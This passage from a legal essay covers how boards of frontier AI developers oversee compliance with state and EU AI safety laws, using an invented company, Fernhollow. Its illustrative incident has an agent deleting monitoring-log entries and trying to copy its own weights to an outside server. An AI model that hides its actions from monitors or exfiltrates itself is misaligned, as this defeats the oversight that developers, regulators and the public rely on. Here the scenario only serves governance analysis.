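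Commentators disagree about how much protection the Trust provides. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees have varied backgrounds, and one of the latest appointees is an astrophysicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

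The Trust can improve the board by choosing good directors, and it must approve some risk reports, but its trustees are not directors. For the oversight duty, a warning that reaches only the trustees has not reached the board. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, but that this restriction does not cover every other remedy. It should not stop a smaller shareholder from bringing a derivative suit over oversight.

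Anthropic's listing also shows why a safety committee needs a written rule on independence. The founders' voting power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies do not need a majority of independent directors, although their audit committees must still be independent. The rules would not prevent an executive from sitting on the safety committee.

#### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

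The three conglomerates divide oversight of compliance among their board committees differently. Alphabet's audit committee long oversaw it. In 2025, to settle a derivative suit over antitrust violations, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. The shareholders' lawyers evidently thought audit and compliance were too much for one committee.

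In 2019, after Facebook's privacy failures, the Federal Trade Commission required the company, now Meta, to create an independent privacy committee of directors. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter, and the chief executive can't remove its members alone. Meta later added product compliance to the committee's work. The same design would suit frontier AI, especially having an outside assessor report directly to directors.

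Microsoft has placed responsible AI with its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and cybersecurity with its audit committee, so the theft of a model could concern both.

These assignments predate SB 53 and use general terms such as "compliance" and "responsible AI". Those terms are broad enough to cover the frontier AI laws, but they don't prove that any director has considered those laws. This matters more at a conglomerate, whose compliance committee also oversees antitrust, privacy and tax. The board could name the acts in the committee's charter by adding one sentence.

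### Who reports to the committee

Four people should report at every regular meeting:

- **The general counsel** covers incidents, filing decisions and regulators.
- **The chief compliance officer** covers the employees' channel, training, and the calendar of legal deadlines.
- **The head of safety** covers test results, departures from the framework and objections from staff.
- **The head of internal audit** checks what the other three have reported, for example by comparing a sample of release statements with the original test records.

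At a company without a chief risk officer, the head of safety may also hold the Code's monitoring role, but only if they do not run research or products.

The head of safety has the greatest need for a private session with directors. The other three already have some route past the chief executive. Professional rules can require a lawyer to report a serious violation to the board. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, whoever runs a compliance program should have direct access to directors, and internal audit usually reports to the audit committee. The head of safety has no comparable protection and often works for the executive whose product launch depends on the test results.

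The private session should be on the agenda of every regular meeting, even if there is nothing to discuss. If it happened only on request, the head of safety would hesitate to ask for one, because asking would amount to accusing a colleague. Ten minutes is usually enough for directors to ask whether anyone overruled the head of safety, whether the head of safety had enough time and computing power, and whether they would have written any of that day's papers differently. No other manager should attend, and directors should not tell the chief executive who said what.

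Officers have their own legal reason to speak up. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers of a Delaware corporation, like its directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster found that these allegations stated a claim for breach of duty. An officer's duty generally covers his or her own area and includes reporting red flags upward. A chief executive or chief compliance officer may be responsible for the whole company, and any officer may have to act on an especially serious warning.

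To win an oversight claim against an officer, as against a director, a shareholder must show bad faith. A head of safety might be acting in bad faith if they learned that a model had been disabling its monitors and deliberately kept quiet about it to protect a launch. An honest misjudgment would not be an oversight breach, though a grossly negligent officer could still face a claim for breach of the duty of care. A company's charter can protect directors, but not officers, from that claim in a derivative suit.

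Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because the complaint showed that they had responded to the problem once they knew of it. Taking a warning to the committee therefore helps protect both the officer and the directors, as long as the directors act on it.

### Dividing the subjects

Each subject needs one lead committee and one officer who is responsible for bringing it.

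| Subject | Lead | Who reports | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework reviews, changes and departures | Safety committee | Head of safety | Full board votes on changes to thresholds, safeguards, release conditions and its own role |
| Releases, extensive internal use and internal-use risk summaries | Safety committee | Head of safety | Full board votes if a release would depart from the framework or depend on a disputed reading |
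| Incidents and near misses | Safety committee | General counsel | Audit committee, if the cost could affect the accounts |
| Public statements about safety | Safety committee | General counsel | Audit committee, for securities filings |
| Employees' warnings | Audit committee | Chief compliance officer | Safety committee, on technical questions; every director receives the disclosures |
| Illinois audit and other outside audits | Audit committee | Head of internal audit | Safety committee follows up technical findings |
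| Regulators' letters, promises to them and pending rules | Safety committee | General counsel | Every director receives the most serious letters |
| Staff, money and computing power for safety | Safety committee | Head of safety | Full board approves the budget |
| Cost of delaying a release | Audit committee | Chief financial officer | Full board, once a year |

The last subject is on the list because a committee with the power to stop a release may be afraid of the financial consequences. Sharma suggests that the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay before a launch, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that the company would break. If the audit committee has already confirmed that the company can survive a delay, the safety committee can decide on the evidence about the model without having to weigh the quarter's lost revenue.

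Subjects will still overlap. The first chair to hear of a matter should take charge of it, tell the other chair the same day, and keep it unless the two agree to move it. If a matter involves an accusation against a member of the lead committee, the other committee takes over. An event on the incident list always goes to the safety chair as well. One director should sit on both committees.

Suppose an anonymous employee alleges that staff hid from the Illinois auditor that a model had failed a biological-weapons test. The message concerns the employees' reporting channel, the audit and the framework. The audit committee investigates the alleged concealment because its chair receives the message first. The safety committee's chair hears about it the same day, because customers may already be using the model.

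#### A sample charter clause

A clause for the safety committee might read:

> The Safety Committee oversees the company's compliance with its published frontier AI framework and with frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, and any later law on the same subject. Every member is an independent director, and the committee meets at least once a quarter. At each regular meeting, the general counsel, the chief compliance officer, the head of safety and the head of internal audit must report to it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The committee then meets the head of safety with no other manager present. It may see any company document, speak to any employee, and hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Its chair reports to the full board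 at the board's next meeting. If the committee has no chair or misses a quarterly meeting, the full board takes over its work until the committee meets again.

The list of laws will go out of date, as New York's did within three months of the governor's signature, so the general counsel should check it every year. Naming the laws is still worthwhile because it prevents a committee from spending a year on AI ethics and treating that as compliance. The final sentence covers the case where a chair resigns and is not replaced.

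### Why a charter proves little

As the Kandi case showed, a charter can count against directors who don't follow it, because it records what they thought the job required. The sample clause therefore sets a modest quarterly minimum. The committee can meet more often, but if its charter promises nine meetings and it holds only five, that looks like neglect.

A charter also describes a committee's powers but doesn't show what information the committee receives. A court judging OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would care less about its power to halt a release than about when it learned of the May and June warnings and from whom.

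Directors can test their reporting arrangements before a lawsuit arises. Once a year, internal audit could choose one incident, one framework change and one employee's warning, and trace each from the first person who knew of it to the directors who read about it. If any of the three never got past a manager, the board should find out why before it rewrites the charter.

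## What would a year of board reporting look like?

Fernhollow AI is an invented company that shows how these reports fit into a year. It is a private Delaware corporation with $3 billion in annual revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. All three state acts apply to it in full, and it has signed the EU Code of Practice because it has European customers. In 2027 it releases three frontier models and has one incident that it must report everywhere.

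Fernhollow has nine directors, a safety committee and an audit committee. The safety committee holds its regular meetings on the mornings of March 31, June 30, September 29 and December 15, and the full board meets the same afternoons.

### The master table

Some reports fall due on dates the company knows a year ahead, so directors can schedule them. Others depend on events, so the company can decide in advance only who writes to directors and how quickly. The legal duties in the table below come from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate, the Illinois General Assembly and the European Commission. The other columns are a proposal.

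**Fixed items**

| Legal duty | Trigger | Paper for directors | Officer | Committee | Timing | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use risk summary (Cal. § 22757.12(d); N.Y. § 1422(2); Ill. § 10(e)) | Every three months | The summary as sent | Head of safety | Safety | Within three business days of sending | Summary and each agency's receipt |
| Employees' disclosures (Cal. Labor Code § 1107.1(e); Ill. § 20(e)) | Every quarter | Disclosures, responses and a summary | Chief compliance officer | Audit; all directors get the papers | A fixed date in mid-quarter | Proof of delivery to each director |
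| Notice of employees' rights (Cal. Labor Code § 1107.1(d); Ill. § 20(d)) | Yearly | Number of covered employees who have acknowledged it | Chief compliance officer | Audit | First regular meeting | Acknowledgments |
| Framework review (Cal. § 22757.12(b)(1); N.Y. § 1421(2)(a); Code, Measure 1.3) | Yearly | Review memo | Head of safety | Safety | September meeting | Memo and list of immaterial changes |
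| Disclosure statement and fee (N.Y. § 1428; Ill. § 18) | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | First statement in full; renewals in the quarterly count | General counsel | Safety | Before the old statement expires | Statement and proof of payment |
| Model report update (Code, Measure 7.6) | Six months after the last report on a most capable model | Note of changes | Head of safety | Safety | Day of sending | Report and changelog |
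| Check on covered-developer status (all three acts) | Last year's revenue | One-line confirmation | Chief financial officer | Audit | First regular meeting | Calculation |

**Items set off by events**

| Legal duty | Trigger | Paper for directors | Officer | Committee | Timing | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and model reports (Cal. § 22757.12(c); N.Y. § 1421(3); Ill. § 10(c); Code, Measure 7.7) | Planned release | Statement of compliance or deviation | Head of safety | Safety; board votes on a deviation or disputed reading | Five business days before release | Statement, evidence and published report |
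| Publication of framework changes (Cal. § 22757.12(b)(2); N.Y. § 1421(2)(b); Code, Measure 1.4) | Managers' draft | Marked-up text, reasons and draft justification | Head of safety | Safety; board votes on major changes | Before the change takes effect | Both versions, justification and vote |
| Incident report (Cal. § 22757.13(c); N.Y. § 1422(3); Ill. § 15(c); Code, Measure 9.3) | An employee recognizes an event on the board's list | First note, then the filing decision | General counsel | Safety | Chair within 24 hours | Incident record, filings and decisions not to file |
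| Answer to a regulator (EU AI Act, Article 91; state subpoenas) | The demand arrives | The demand in full | General counsel | Safety | Chair within 24 hours, all directors within three business days | Correspondence log |
| Revised disclosure statement (N.Y. § 1428(2); Ill. § 18(b)) | A sale of the model or a material change in the details | Revised statement | General counsel | Safety | Next quarterly papers | Revised statement |
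| Notice of a large model (EU AI Act, Article 52) | Plan to pass 10^25 operations | Notice as sent | General counsel | Safety | Next quarterly papers | Notice and computing estimate |

The disclosure statements carry more risk than their short entries suggest. Illinois, like New York, bans companies from operating without a current statement, and in both states the ban also covers a company that hasn't paid its share of the state's costs. If the finance department overlooks an invoice, the company may be operating unlawfully. Each statement must name three contacts and, at a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more. A funding round that creates a new 5% owner is probably a material change, and a contact's resignation may be one too.

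The Code requires companies to keep incident records for five years and a model's main documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Fernhollow keeps everything in the table for ten years, which is simpler than sorting the records by retention period.

### Fernhollow's 2027

The company filed its first disclosure statements in December 2026, and it had already notified the Commission of all three models.

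| Date | Kind | What happens | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Fixed | Internal-use summary goes to three states | Copy |
| January 29 | Fixed | Covered employees get their yearly notice | Figures at the next meeting |
| February 12 | Fixed | First-quarter disclosures | Full set |
| February 23 | Event | Release of Fern 3 | Statement on February 16, then a half-hour call |
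| March 31 | Fixed | Regular meeting | Quarterly papers, revenue check |
| April 15 | Fixed | Internal-use summary | Copy |
| April 20 | Event | Staff discover an incident | Note to the chair by April 21 |
| April 23 | Event | Four incident reports go out | Copies |
| April 28 | Event | Special meeting | Managers' plan for restarting the system |
| May 14 | Fixed | Second-quarter disclosures | Full set |
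| May 21 | Event | Four-week update to the AI Office | Copy |
| May 28 | Event | Updated model report for Fern 3 | Note of changes |
| June 30 | Fixed | Regular meeting; board votes on a framework revision | Quarterly papers, marked-up text |
| July 2 | Event | Company publishes the revision and sends it to the AI Office | Published text |
| July 13 | Event | Release of Fern 3.5 | Statement on July 6 |
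| July 15 | Fixed | Internal-use summary, covering the April incident | Copy |
| August 10 | Event | Last day for the final incident report to the AI Office | Copy |
| August 13 | Fixed | Third-quarter disclosures | Full set |
| August 24 | Event | AI Office sends a formal request, with an answer due September 14 | Request, to all directors by August 27 |
| September 29 | Fixed | Regular meeting; yearly framework review | Quarterly papers, review memo |
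| October 15 | Fixed | Internal-use summary | Copy |
| October 19 | Event | Release of Fern 4 | Statement on October 12, then a half-hour call |
| November 12 | Fixed | Fourth-quarter disclosures | Full set |
| December 10 | Fixed | Company renews its Illinois disclosure statement | Line in the quarterly count |
| December 15 | Fixed | Regular meeting | Quarterly papers, choice of auditor, calendar for 2028 |

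The six-monthly model report update never appears in the calendar, because each release or incident produces a new report before six months have passed.

Fernhollow sends employees' disclosures to directors on dates that don't depend on board meetings, so that it won't break the quarterly rule if a meeting is postponed. If it handed them out at the June 30 meeting and that meeting was postponed by a day, directors would receive no disclosures in the second quarter.

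In January, before the March meeting, the head of safety should also check the developer's framework against New York's requirements, a task that appears in neither table. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. From January 1, 2027, New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, so a framework that satisfied California in 2026 may be too vague for New York.

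#### The April incident

At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, April 20, an engineer finds that an agent running on Fern 3, which the company uses to maintain its own software, has deleted entries from its monitoring log and begun copying its weights to a rented server outside the company. Engineers cut the connection before the copy is complete, and nobody is in danger.

The general counsel concludes that the agent used deception to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That makes the event a critical safety incident in all three states. Under the Code, a model's transfer of its own weights out of secure storage counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Reports are due to New York and Illinois by 2 p.m. on Friday, April 23, to the AI Office by Sunday, April 25, and to California by May 5. Fernhollow files all four on Friday morning so that every authority gets the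 same account at the same time.

Besides regular updates to the AI Office, the Code calls for a developer to review its framework and model report if an incident undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. Fernhollow resolves the incident on June 11, so its final incident report is due by August 10.

### Why four meetings a year are not enough

Staff find the incident on day 20 of the second quarter of 2027, which runs 91 days from April 1 to June 30. The 72-hour deadline falls on day 23 and California's 15-day deadline on day 35. If directors first heard of the incident at the regular meeting on day 91, that would be 68 days after the earlier deadline and 56 days after the later one. By then the company would have filed four reports and an update, revised the model report, and considered the matter closed for 19 days, so directors could still criticize the response but no longer affect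 it.

Choosing day 20 doesn't exaggerate the problem. If directors meet on the last day of a 91-day quarter, they meet by a 72-hour deadline only when someone finds the incident in the last four days, and by a 15-day deadline only when someone finds it in the last 16. Holding more meetings hardly helps, since a committee would have to meet about 120 times a year to be sure of meeting within 72 hours of every incident.

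Quarterly meetings would also have come too late for most of Fernhollow's other events. Directors would have first discussed the three releases 36, 78 and 57 days after customers got the models. The answer to the AI Office's August request was due 15 days before the September meeting. Of the year's six events, only the framework revision could conveniently wait for a regular meeting, because managers chose its date.

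A board that relied on quarterly meetings alone would still have a reporting system, and Delaware law might require nothing more. Even so, the company can easily fill the gaps between meetings by sending directors notes, copies and release statements as events happen, leaving the regular meetings for matters that need discussion.

### How often comparable committees meet

The state acts put information on a quarterly schedule, but none of them requires directors to meet. Disclosures must be "shared" with directors, and an email satisfies that requirement. The Code doesn't specify how often the committee that oversees risk should meet.

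Boeing provides the best evidence. In February 2022, Vice Chancellor Zurn approved the settlement of the first Boeing suit. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) lists what the company agreed to do:

- have the chief aerospace safety officer report to the full board at least twice a year
- have that officer and the chief engineer see that the safety committee learns of employees' reports, significant communications with the Federal Aviation Administration, and its safety directives and certificates
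- allow only independent directors on the safety committee
- add a director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with such a background
- create an ombudsperson program, through which employees could raise concerns
- write into the bylaws that different people must serve as chief executive and board chair
- keep considering safety when setting top executives' pay
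- publish the safety improvements it had made since the crashes

The ombudsperson program had to last five years and the other measures at least four. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders, dates the final judgment to March 22, 2022. If the periods ran from then, most of the terms expired in March 2026.

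Zurn's list doesn't specify how many times the committee should meet. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) has the committee meet alongside regular board meetings and whenever its chair calls a meeting. The charter also requires every meeting to cover significant safety events since the last one, with enough information for directors to understand the judgments managers made in responding. The committee met about every six weeks between 2022 and mid-2024.

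These terms are weak evidence of what the law requires, because two sides bargained over them and Zurn asked only whether the result was reasonable. They are better evidence of what well-informed opponents of the old board thought worth having. One shareholder, Walter Ryan, also wanted a certified pilot on the board, but Zurn was not convinced that a pilot would be more suitable than the experts the settlement already required.

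The minimum of two reports a year looks too low for an AI developer. Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for Boeing's shareholders, told the court that their stronger claim was about the time between the two crashes, when directors should have seen the need for closer oversight. That period lasted less than five months, so a board that received a safety report every six months might have received none during it. California and Illinois already require directors to see employees' disclosures twice as often as Boeing's charter requires its committee to review the reporting portal.

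Evidence from other industries also points to a quarterly minimum. When a drug company settles federal health-care fraud allegations, the Department of Health and Human Services often has it sign a corporate integrity agreement, which usually requires the board or one of its committees to meet at least quarterly to oversee compliance. Nuclear plants send performance figures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every quarter, which puts managers on the same schedule but doesn't show how often directors discuss the figures.

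Fernhollow's safety committee meets seven times in 2027: four regular meetings, one special meeting in April, and calls before the February and October releases. The July release needs no call, because the statement shows no departure from the framework and no disputed reading. Boeing's committee meets more often, about nine times a year, but it also oversees aircraft production. A developer that released a model every month would probably need more meetings.

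### A quarterly agenda

The safety committee's June 30 meeting lasts two and a half hours. Directors received the papers a week earlier, so nobody reads them aloud.

| Minutes | Item | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unfinished tasks from March | Chair |
| 15 | One-page report: anything late, missed or worse than last quarter | General counsel |
| 35 | April incident: cause, repairs and remaining doubts | General counsel and head of safety |
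| 25 | Framework revision: whether to recommend it to the board | Head of safety |
| 15 | Fern 3.5: commitments that might be hard to meet by July 13 | Head of safety |
| 10 | Regulators' questions, promises and pending rules | General counsel |
| 10 | Technical questions raised by employees' disclosures | Chief compliance officer |
| 10 | Check of the Fern 3 release statement against the test records | Head of internal audit |
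| 10 | Private session with the head of safety | Chair |
| 15 | Directors alone: decisions, and what to tell the board | Chair |

The incident takes the most time because it raises the hardest question, which is whether the company can trust its logs after a model has altered them. If the meeting runs late, the chair should postpone discussion of the pending rules and keep the private session. In a quarter with no serious incident and no revision, the same agenda takes about an hour and a half.

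Four meetings of this length come to ten hours a year, far more than Kandi's audit committee managed in over two years.

### The one-page report

The general counsel compiles the page, and each quarter the head of internal audit checks three of its figures against the original records. These are the figures for the second quarter, up to June 23.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Comment |
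|---|---|---|---|
| Legal filings made on time | 5 of 5 | 8 of 9 | Illinois got the April internal-use summary a day late |
| Framework commitments met | 38 of 38 | 37 of 38 | A monthly test of monitoring ran four days late in May |
| Safety events and near misses | 9 | 14 | Monitors caught 11; staff noticed 3 |
| Events on the board's list that reached the chair within 24 hours | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | The slowest took 21 hours |
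| Events reported to an authority | 0 | 1 | The April incident |
| Events made public | 1 | 2 | The April incident and one near miss |
| Employees' disclosures received | 1 | 3 | Two remain open, the older for 47 days |
| Complaints of retaliation | 0 | 0 | None |
| Formal demands from regulators | 0 | 0 | New York asked two technical questions |
| Overdue repairs | 1 of 4 | 2 of 9 | Both concern the protection of logs |
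| Computing power the safety team received, as a share of its request | 95% | 82% | Training for Fern 4 took priority |

Below the table, managers state in a few lines what they want the committee to decide. In June, they ask it to recommend the framework revision and to consider whether the safety team needs a guaranteed share of computing power.

The page is useful mainly for the questions it raises. The late test may be connected to the drop in computing power. If so, the company broke its own framework because it gave its chips to a training run. It would also need those chips to test Fern 4 before October. The rise from 9 events to 14 could mean that the models behave worse or that the monitors have improved, and the figures alone don't show which. Directors should also ask why the company has made only two of the 14 public, although there may be good reasons.

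Many board reports rate each subject green, amber or red. Managers choose the colors, so a board that sees only the colors gets the managers' opinion without the facts behind it. Managers might well have rated a one-day delay green, though in theory it exposes the company to a penalty in Illinois.

### What changes in January 2028

Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year after most of the act.

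| Illinois duty | Section | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | 10(a) | January 1, 2028 |
| Review the framework yearly and publish changes | 10(b) | No separate date |
| Transparency report with each release | 10(c) | January 1, 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | 10(d) | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| Internal-use risk summaries | 10(e) | January 1, 2027 |
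| No misleading statements | 10(f) | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports | 15 | January 1, 2027 |
| Disclosure statement | 18 | January 1, 2027 |
| Employees' channel and quarterly sharing | 20 | January 1, 2027 |

The yearly review is the one entry that may not apply yet. The duty probably begins in 2028, because a company can't review a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. But the act defines a framework broadly enough to cover the document Fernhollow already publishes for California, so the duty could begin sooner.

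The same doubt affects penalties. Section 25 penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and gives no start date. The Illinois Attorney General could argue that Fernhollow's late monitoring test in May 2027 violated Illinois law as well as California's. The company would answer that the duty to comply comes from Section 10(a), which doesn't apply until 2028. That is the better reading, but the company gains nothing by relying on it, because it has to follow its framework in California and New York anyway.

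By January 1, 2028, Fernhollow must have a framework on its website that meets the Illinois requirements, and its existing one should meet them. The audit needs more preparation. The act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but doesn't set a deadline for the report or specify the period the first audit must cover. An auditor could ask for records of releases and internal-use summaries from 2027, when those duties were already in force. Fernhollow's internal audit staff therefore rehearse the audit in the fall of 2027, while there is still time to find missing records.

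The audit committee chooses the auditor on December 15, 2027. California may not yet have published its criteria for verification organizations, so the committee may not know whether the firm will qualify as one. A one-year contract would let the committee choose again.

The contract should also fix the delivery date, because the company must publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report. If the report arrives on September 13, 2028, the safety and audit committees can discuss it at their regular meetings on September 27 and still have 16 days before the October 13 deadline. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, which may be longer than the ten years it keeps everything else.

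## What should the minutes show, and can a fuller record hurt directors?

If a shareholder sues Fernhollow's directors over the April incident, the court will rely largely on the board's own papers to decide whether the case can go ahead. The directors therefore need minutes that prove what they did, even though those minutes will also show what they knew.

### How a shareholder gets the records

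Suppose a Fernhollow shareholder reads the company's public account of the April incident and suspects that directors ignored earlier warnings. The shareholder can send the company a written demand, under oath, to inspect its records. The demand must state a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and describe the records with reasonable particularity. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

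The shareholder needs only a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. An attorney general's complaint that describes ignored warnings would probably supply one, and press reports may help too. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* explains that the Delaware Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in a case about Paramount Global addressed when reporting based on confidential sources can count. The ruling matters to AI developers because much of the reporting on their safety problems relies on unnamed employees.

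The shareholder's lawyers then look for gaps. If a year of minutes never mentions SB 53, the framework or any incident, the judge will probably infer, as the court did in *Marchand*, that the directors never discussed them.

A company can require the shareholder to agree that everything it produces counts as part of any later complaint. This stops the shareholder from quoting one sentence out of context. However, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights refused to let directors use documents "hand selected by the company" to rewrite a well-pleaded complaint. Full minutes can therefore defeat an unreasonable inference but won't settle a disputed fact.

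### What the 2025 amendments changed

Before March 2025, Section 220 did not define "books and records". According to Perkins Coie (2025), judges could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records were not enough, although Morris James describes such orders as the exception.

The amended Section 220 lists nine categories of records (reproduced by Counsel Stack). The most useful for an oversight claim are minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any action the board or its committees took, and materials they received in connection with those actions. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that informal email is not on the list. A shareholder who wants other records has to meet a higher standard.

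| Records | What the shareholder must show |
|---|---|
| Listed records, such as minutes | Good faith, a proper purpose, and records specifically related to that purpose |
| The "functional equivalent" of missing minutes | All of the above, that the company doesn't have the minutes, and that the substitutes are necessary and essential to the purpose |
| Anything else, such as emails | Good faith and a proper purpose, a compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential |

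These limits apply before a lawsuit. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the shareholder can seek emails through discovery like any other litigant.

#### When minutes are missing

Two rulings by magistrates of the Delaware Court of Chancery show how the new rules work. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (2025), the chairman of an events platform had refused to give basic financial records to its chief executive, who was also a large shareholder. The company never properly defended the case, so the magistrate accepted the chief executive's allegations as true. He inferred that the company probably didn't have the records, because it had withheld them from its chief executive, and ordered it to produce substitutes. A substitute for minutes must contain substantially the same information as the minutes would and allow a reasonable reader to draw substantially the same conclusions.

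The shareholders did less well in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), a case over the $12.3 billion sale of a payroll-software company. Dayforce's board had gone into executive session at three meetings and kept no separate minutes of the sessions. The magistrate agreed that this helped to justify an investigation, but refused to order the company to produce emails or notes. She reasoned that missing minutes did not prove that other records existed or that the shareholders needed them.

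The difference seems to be that Dayforce had minutes of the meetings, while Unation appeared to have none. An AI developer whose safety committee kept no minutes could therefore have to hand over slides and emails that show what the committee discussed. If the committee kept thin minutes, the developer could probably keep its emails private, but those minutes would then be most of what the judge saw.

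#### Papers that directors only receive

The list covers materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken". Many of the papers a safety committee needs, such as internal-use risk summaries and incident notes, are only for information. A company could argue that a shareholder has no right to those papers.

Directors shouldn't rely on that argument. The Dayforce magistrate found that financial forecasts the board had reviewed met even the higher standard, and ordered the company to produce them. A company that wants to prove its directors were informed will need to produce such papers even without a court order, and it will look evasive if it produces only the reassuring ones.

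Notes and calls between meetings can easily leave no formal record. When Fernhollow's general counsel writes to the committee chair about an incident, or the committee holds a call before a release, the next set of papers should include the note or a short minute of the call. Otherwise, the best evidence that directors responded promptly may be only in one person's inbox.

### What a good entry contains

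For each subject, the minutes should record the paper the directors received and its date, the main questions they asked, what they decided, and who will do what by when. This is how Fernhollow's safety committee might record the late monitoring test at its June 30 meeting. A bare entry would read:

> The general counsel presented the quarterly safety report. Discussion followed.

An adequate one would read:

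> The committee received the quarterly report on June 23. The general counsel said the company ran May's monitoring test four days later than the framework requires. Directors asked whether a shortage of computing power was the cause. The head of safety said it was, and that the shortage arose because training for Fern 4 had used chips the safety team had requested. Directors asked whether the same shortage could delay safety tests of Fern 4. The head of safety said it could. The committee asked the chief executive to reserve enough computing power for every test the framework requires, and to confirm this in writing by July 9. The head of internal audit will report on September 29 whether the June, July and August tests ran on time. The discussion took 12 minutes.

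The bare entry could describe a careful discussion or a meeting where nobody noticed the late test. The adequate entry records a departure from the framework, and a plaintiff would quote it. But it also shows that directors found the cause, asked about the next risk and arranged to check the repair. It states the facts without calling them a violation of SB 53, because that is a legal conclusion for counsel to draw.

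Minutes shouldn't be a transcript. They don't need to name the director who asked each question, but they should name any director who wants to record a dissent. Committees should be wary of software that records and transcribes meetings. A shareholder might not get the transcript under Section 220, but would probably get it in discovery, including every careless remark.

The length of an entry should match the importance of its subject. Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, advises against recording a trivial matter in detail and a major one in a few words. He describes a recent case, *NCP US Terminals v. Odfjell*, in which board members disagreed about whether they had discussed a matter. The judge found that they had, because it was on the agenda and had its own slide. But that ruling came after a trial, and directors can't count on a judge to fill gaps in their favor on a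 motion to dismiss.

The minutes also need an entry for the private session with the head of safety. It can state how long the session lasted, which subjects it covered and what the committee will follow up. It should leave out the head of safety's criticisms of colleagues, since the chief executive may read the minutes.

The committee should approve the minutes of each meeting at the next one, because delay makes even accurate minutes look as if they were prepared for court. In a 2007 case about the sale of the software company Netsmart, a Delaware judge criticized directors for approving a batch of old minutes after shareholders sued.

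### Legal advice, trade secrets and security

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide an incident by having its general counsel describe it. The minutes should record facts and decisions in ordinary paragraphs, and legal advice in a separate, marked paragraph that the company can redact.

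Recording a decision not to report an incident needs particular care, because the general counsel's memo is mostly legal advice. The unredacted part of the minutes should show that the committee received the memo, asked about it and set a date for reviewing the decision. If everything useful is redacted, the directors have little to show a judge, and they generally can't rely on legal advice in their defense while keeping it secret.

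Privilege isn't absolute either. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that Walmart give shareholders some privileged documents about alleged bribery in Mexico, because they had shown good cause. Directors should assume that a judge may read the paragraphs marked privileged.

The amended statute lets a company redact passages, including trade secrets, that aren't specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that the statute also expressly allows reasonable restrictions on the confidentiality and use of the records. Fernhollow could redact its training methods from a paper on employees' complaints. But if the shareholder is investigating how an agent altered the monitoring logs, the weakness in those logs is probably relevant, and the company would have to rely on confidentiality terms.

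Details that would help an attacker, such as the location of model weights or an unrepaired flaw, belong in a numbered annex on a restricted system. The minutes can identify the annex and record that directors read it. Any inspection could then take place on company premises, with no copies made. If a complaint would reveal the details, the Court of Chancery can let the parties file it confidentially, with a redacted version for the public.

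California requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, so several versions of the same document may exist. Fernhollow should file the public version, the full version and the directors' copy together, with the reasons for each redaction.

Five years is a minimum and may be too short. Delaware shareholders ordinarily have three years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty, but they can have longer if the company concealed the wrong. A company that deletes the full version after five years could destroy evidence its directors need. It should keep board minutes permanently and stop all routine deletion of relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

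### Can better reports make directors easier to sue?

Fernhollow's one-page report for the second quarter lists 14 safety events and near misses, a late test and two overdue repairs. A shareholder could call any of these a red flag. A board with no such report would have no red flags in its minutes, so a lawyer might argue that good reporting only replaces a first-prong claim with a second-prong one. The Clovis case best supports this argument.

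#### Clovis Oncology

Clovis had no products on the market and depended on Roci, an experimental lung-cancer drug competing with one from AstraZeneca. Investors and regulators judged Roci by its response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank. According to the complaint, a response counted under the trial's rules only if a later scan confirmed it.

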